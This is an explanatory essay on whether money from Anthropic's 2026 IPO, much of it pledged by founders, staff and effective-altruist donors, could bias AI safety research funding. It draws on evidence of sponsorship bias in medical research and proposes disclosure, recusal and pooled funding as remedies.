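Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all causes since 2014. AI safety gets a small part of this, and Longterm Wiki's page *Dustin Moskovitz* cites estimates of $50 million to $64 million for 2024, depending on what counts as safety research. Coefficient Giving's share of all philanthropy for AI safety is uncertain, because funders define the field differently and many private donors don't publish their grants. But few others give on that scale. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn partly finances, recommended about $34 million in grants in 2025, mostly for work on AI.

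The main donors behind both funders invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 Moskovitz and Tuna moved a stake worth $500 million into a non-profit so that they wouldn't profit personally. But if the non-profit keeps the shares, it will have more to give away when Anthropic prospers. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold Bankman-Fried's stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, so that stake no longer matters here.

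People also move between effective altruist institutions and Anthropic. Karnofsky and Carlsmith, both formerly of Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. That spring, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Carlsmith showed his letter, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, but the published version still criticised every developer's plans.

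Anthropic's leaders have distanced themselves from effective altruism over time, as Shultz traces in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (2026). In 2010 Dario Amodei wrote a GiveWell blog post about whether $10,000 would do more good fighting tuberculosis in adults or vaccinating African children. Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding website described them as "both excited about effective altruism". In 2023 Dario said he wasn't an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", and in 2025 Daniela called the name "a bit of an outdated term". By November 2026 Dario denied any link to the movement, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026).

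A flat denial of the connection between Anthropic and effective altruism makes it harder for outsiders to take that connection into account when they judge what the movement says about the company. People's views do change, though, and any company had reason to avoid the label after FTX collapsed.

### Nearly $250 billion in promises

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each in November 2026. At that price, the gifts that the company and its people have promised were worth about 40 per cent of what all Americans gave to charity in 2025:

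| Source | Value at the offering price | When the money can move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven founders, 80 per cent of their equity | $112 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5 per cent of the company | $70 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | $20 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff pledges | $46 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |

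The underlying figures come from Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*. The figures for staff pledges and the match come from a TechCrunch estimate, adjusted here to the offering price. All four amounts rise and fall with the share price.

The founders' pledge is the least certain. Anthropic describes it in its prospectus as a "voluntary, revocable" expression of intent, so nobody could enforce it. If the founders keep their word, they will still have about $28 billion, or $4 billion each on average. The employees' pledges are firmer. About half the staff take part in the donation programme, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge. But many will give through donor-advised funds, which hold charitable money with no deadline for paying it out.

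The Public Benefit Fund belongs entirely to Anthropic. Anthropic said in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it wouldn't use the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations anywhere. It funds political work separately, and gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### How honest people can lose their independence

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Williams argued that effective altruism had grown too close to the AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and called on "humanists" to take the lead. The charge that it is too close to the companies is serious even if everyone involved is honest and nobody wants to hand the future to AI.

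Suppose a research group relies on Anthropic's shareholders for most of its budget. It can safely publish a finding that the company's safeguards work, but it risks its own survival if it concludes that the government should stop Anthropic from training its next model. The group has lost some independence even if the safeguards do work, just as a judge paid by one of the parties would lack independence even if that party deserved to win.

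Donors could also produce a one-sided field without cutting any grants or pressing anyone to change their mind. In a hypothetical example, half of the money for AI safety goes to groups that want binding limits on AI companies and half to groups whose work suits the companies. If funding grows by 10 per cent a year for the first set of groups and 40 per cent for the second, the first set's share falls from 50 to 23 per cent in five years.

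Effective altruists may find this conflict unusually hard to notice, because they plan to give the money away. A 1 per cent fall in Anthropic's value takes $1.1 billion from the founders' pledge. At MacAskill's 2015 price of about $3,400 per life, that money would save about 330,000 lives. Charities couldn't spend that much at that price, but the sum still gives a kind person a moral reason to want the shares to rise. Even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction could save more lives than that in expectation, but donors can only guess at the risk, while they can look up the share price every day. Funders depend on experts for that guess, and many of those experts work at the companies.

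### What drug companies' money does to research

Medicine has the best evidence on how sponsors influence research. In a 2017 review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27 per cent more likely than others to report that the treatment worked. They were also 34 per cent more likely to draw favourable conclusions, and standard measures of study quality didn't explain the difference.

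Erick Turner and colleagues showed one way this happens by comparing 74 trials of antidepressants in the US drug regulator's files with what appeared in journals. The regulator considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, three were published as the regulator saw them, 22 were never published, and 11 were published in a form that made the drug look effective. A doctor who read every published paper would have believed that almost all the trials had succeeded.

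Published commentary also tends to favour the companies that fund its authors. Henry Stelfox and colleagues examined a 1990s dispute over the safety of a group of heart drugs. They found that 96 per cent of the authors who defended the drugs had financial ties to the manufacturers, compared with 37 per cent of the critics. The companies may have changed some authors' minds or chosen people who already agreed with them, and either would skew what doctors read in the drugs' favour.

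The bias should be weaker in AI in one respect, because many donors to AI safety fear the technology and want governments to regulate it, whereas a drug company wants its product approved. But the bias would also be harder to detect. Turner could detect the missing drug trials only because the regulator had a complete list, and AI safety has no such list of studies begun or grants refused.

### Criticism the money didn't prevent

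Some groups that effective altruists fund have harmed Anthropic, or tried to. Open Philanthropy gave the Center for AI Safety more than $9 million in 2022 and 2023. In 2024 the centre's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian bill that Anthropic wanted to weaken. The centre also publishes AI Frontiers, the magazine that ran Williams's article and Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies. But those grants were several years old by 2026, so the centre had less to lose than a group awaiting its next payment.

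Zvi Mowshowitz has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants, yet he is among Anthropic's most persistent critics. When the company's draft AI bill leaked in October 2026, he judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), because it would have overridden so much state law. METR, which doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, said publicly that Anthropic had understated how fast its research was accelerating. As Nolan reports, several prominent safety researchers broke with the company just before its listing, when staying on good terms with it would have paid best.

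The evidence on the other side is sparser and harder to interpret. In 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, stopped funding several areas, which cost Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization that runs LessWrong, a major funder. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, had just exposed Anthropic's secret non-disparagement agreements. But Good Ventures also withdrew from other causes, some of them unconnected with AI, and cited its limited attention and the risk to its reputation. Retaliation is therefore unlikely, but the episode shows how much one couple's preferences can affect which critics get funded.

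The leaders' failure to act on the warnings about Bankman-Fried, an earlier donor, is more worrying.

The public criticism is strong evidence that money hasn't silenced the movement so far. It can't show how many projects funders turned down or how many researchers decided not to apply, since there is little public record of either. It also dates from before most of Anthropic's money was available to donate. Critics within the movement have proposed a fairer test. Over the next five years, they expect money from Anthropic shares to exceed 40 per cent of the funding for AI safety non-profits, and groups that call for binding limits to grow more slowly than the rest.

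### Will the money go to the poor and to animals?

Much of the money is expected to go to causes other than AI. Peter Singer told Pollard that the new wealth is "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce extreme poverty. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveDirectly has been stockpiling cheap mobile phones so that it can send cash to many more poor households. Woo's *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* describes a possible windfall for wild animals.

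This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the pledges are mainly a way of buying influence. A bednet protects a child equally well whoever paid for it, and malaria charities don't judge Anthropic, so the money can't distort their judgement of it. But AI safety is such a small field that a small share of the money could dominate it. If staff gave away a tenth of their pledged and matched shares each year, and 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $330 million a year at the offering price. That is five times the higher estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent on it in 2024.

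A few grant-makers would probably direct much of this money. According to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Coefficient Giving is a favourite of Anthropic's executives and will likely be one of the two main channels for AI wealth. The other is the OpenAI Foundation, whose fortune depends on OpenAI's value. Pirate Wires (2026), an outlet hostile to effective altruism, names Longview Philanthropy as another group about to become very powerful.

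Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said at a public discussion in July that he didn't expect the organisation to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role" and that he saw plenty of room for others. The head of Wild Animal Initiative told Pollard that effective altruists had learned after FTX not to rely too heavily on one funder. Ten American foundations outside the movement, led by MacArthur and Omidyar Network, have promised $500 million over five years for work on AI and society. Having a variety of funders is the best protection, but only if the others will pay for the same research. It would also give critics little more safety if all the funders held Anthropic shares.

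### What disclosure would settle

Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient Giving, has urged charities expecting Anthropic money to invest in "high-integrity conduct" before the money arrives, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* The same article discloses that a donor it discusses has given to Transformer's publisher. The field needs more disclosures like this, which take little effort.

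The most useful figure would be the percentage of each AI safety group's income that comes from people or funds holding shares in AI companies. Grant-makers could also report how many applications they refused from groups seeking binding limits and how many from other applicants. Researchers can now argue only from examples, but with these figures they could check whether critics of the companies do worse than other applicants with similar records.

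Disclosure wouldn't show whether a particular judgement was biased, and it can make advice worse. In an experiment published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and about $24 if they did. Once the estimators had been warned, the advisers apparently felt freer to exaggerate, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

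In 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to people at OpenAI, but he still took the board seat that came with the grant. A recusal rule would go further than disclosure by keeping anyone who owns Anthropic shares, or whose spouse works there, out of decisions about grants for AI policy and evaluation. Once the restrictions on sales end, donors could sell their shares before funding work that might reduce the company's value. They could also fund groups several years in advance, so that a group could publish an unwelcome finding without losing its next budget.

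Pooling the money is another option. Since 1980 American car makers and the US Environmental Protection Agency have jointly funded the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution under an independent board. In 2000 the institute confirmed a disputed finding that fine particles shorten lives, although the car makers would have preferred the opposite result.
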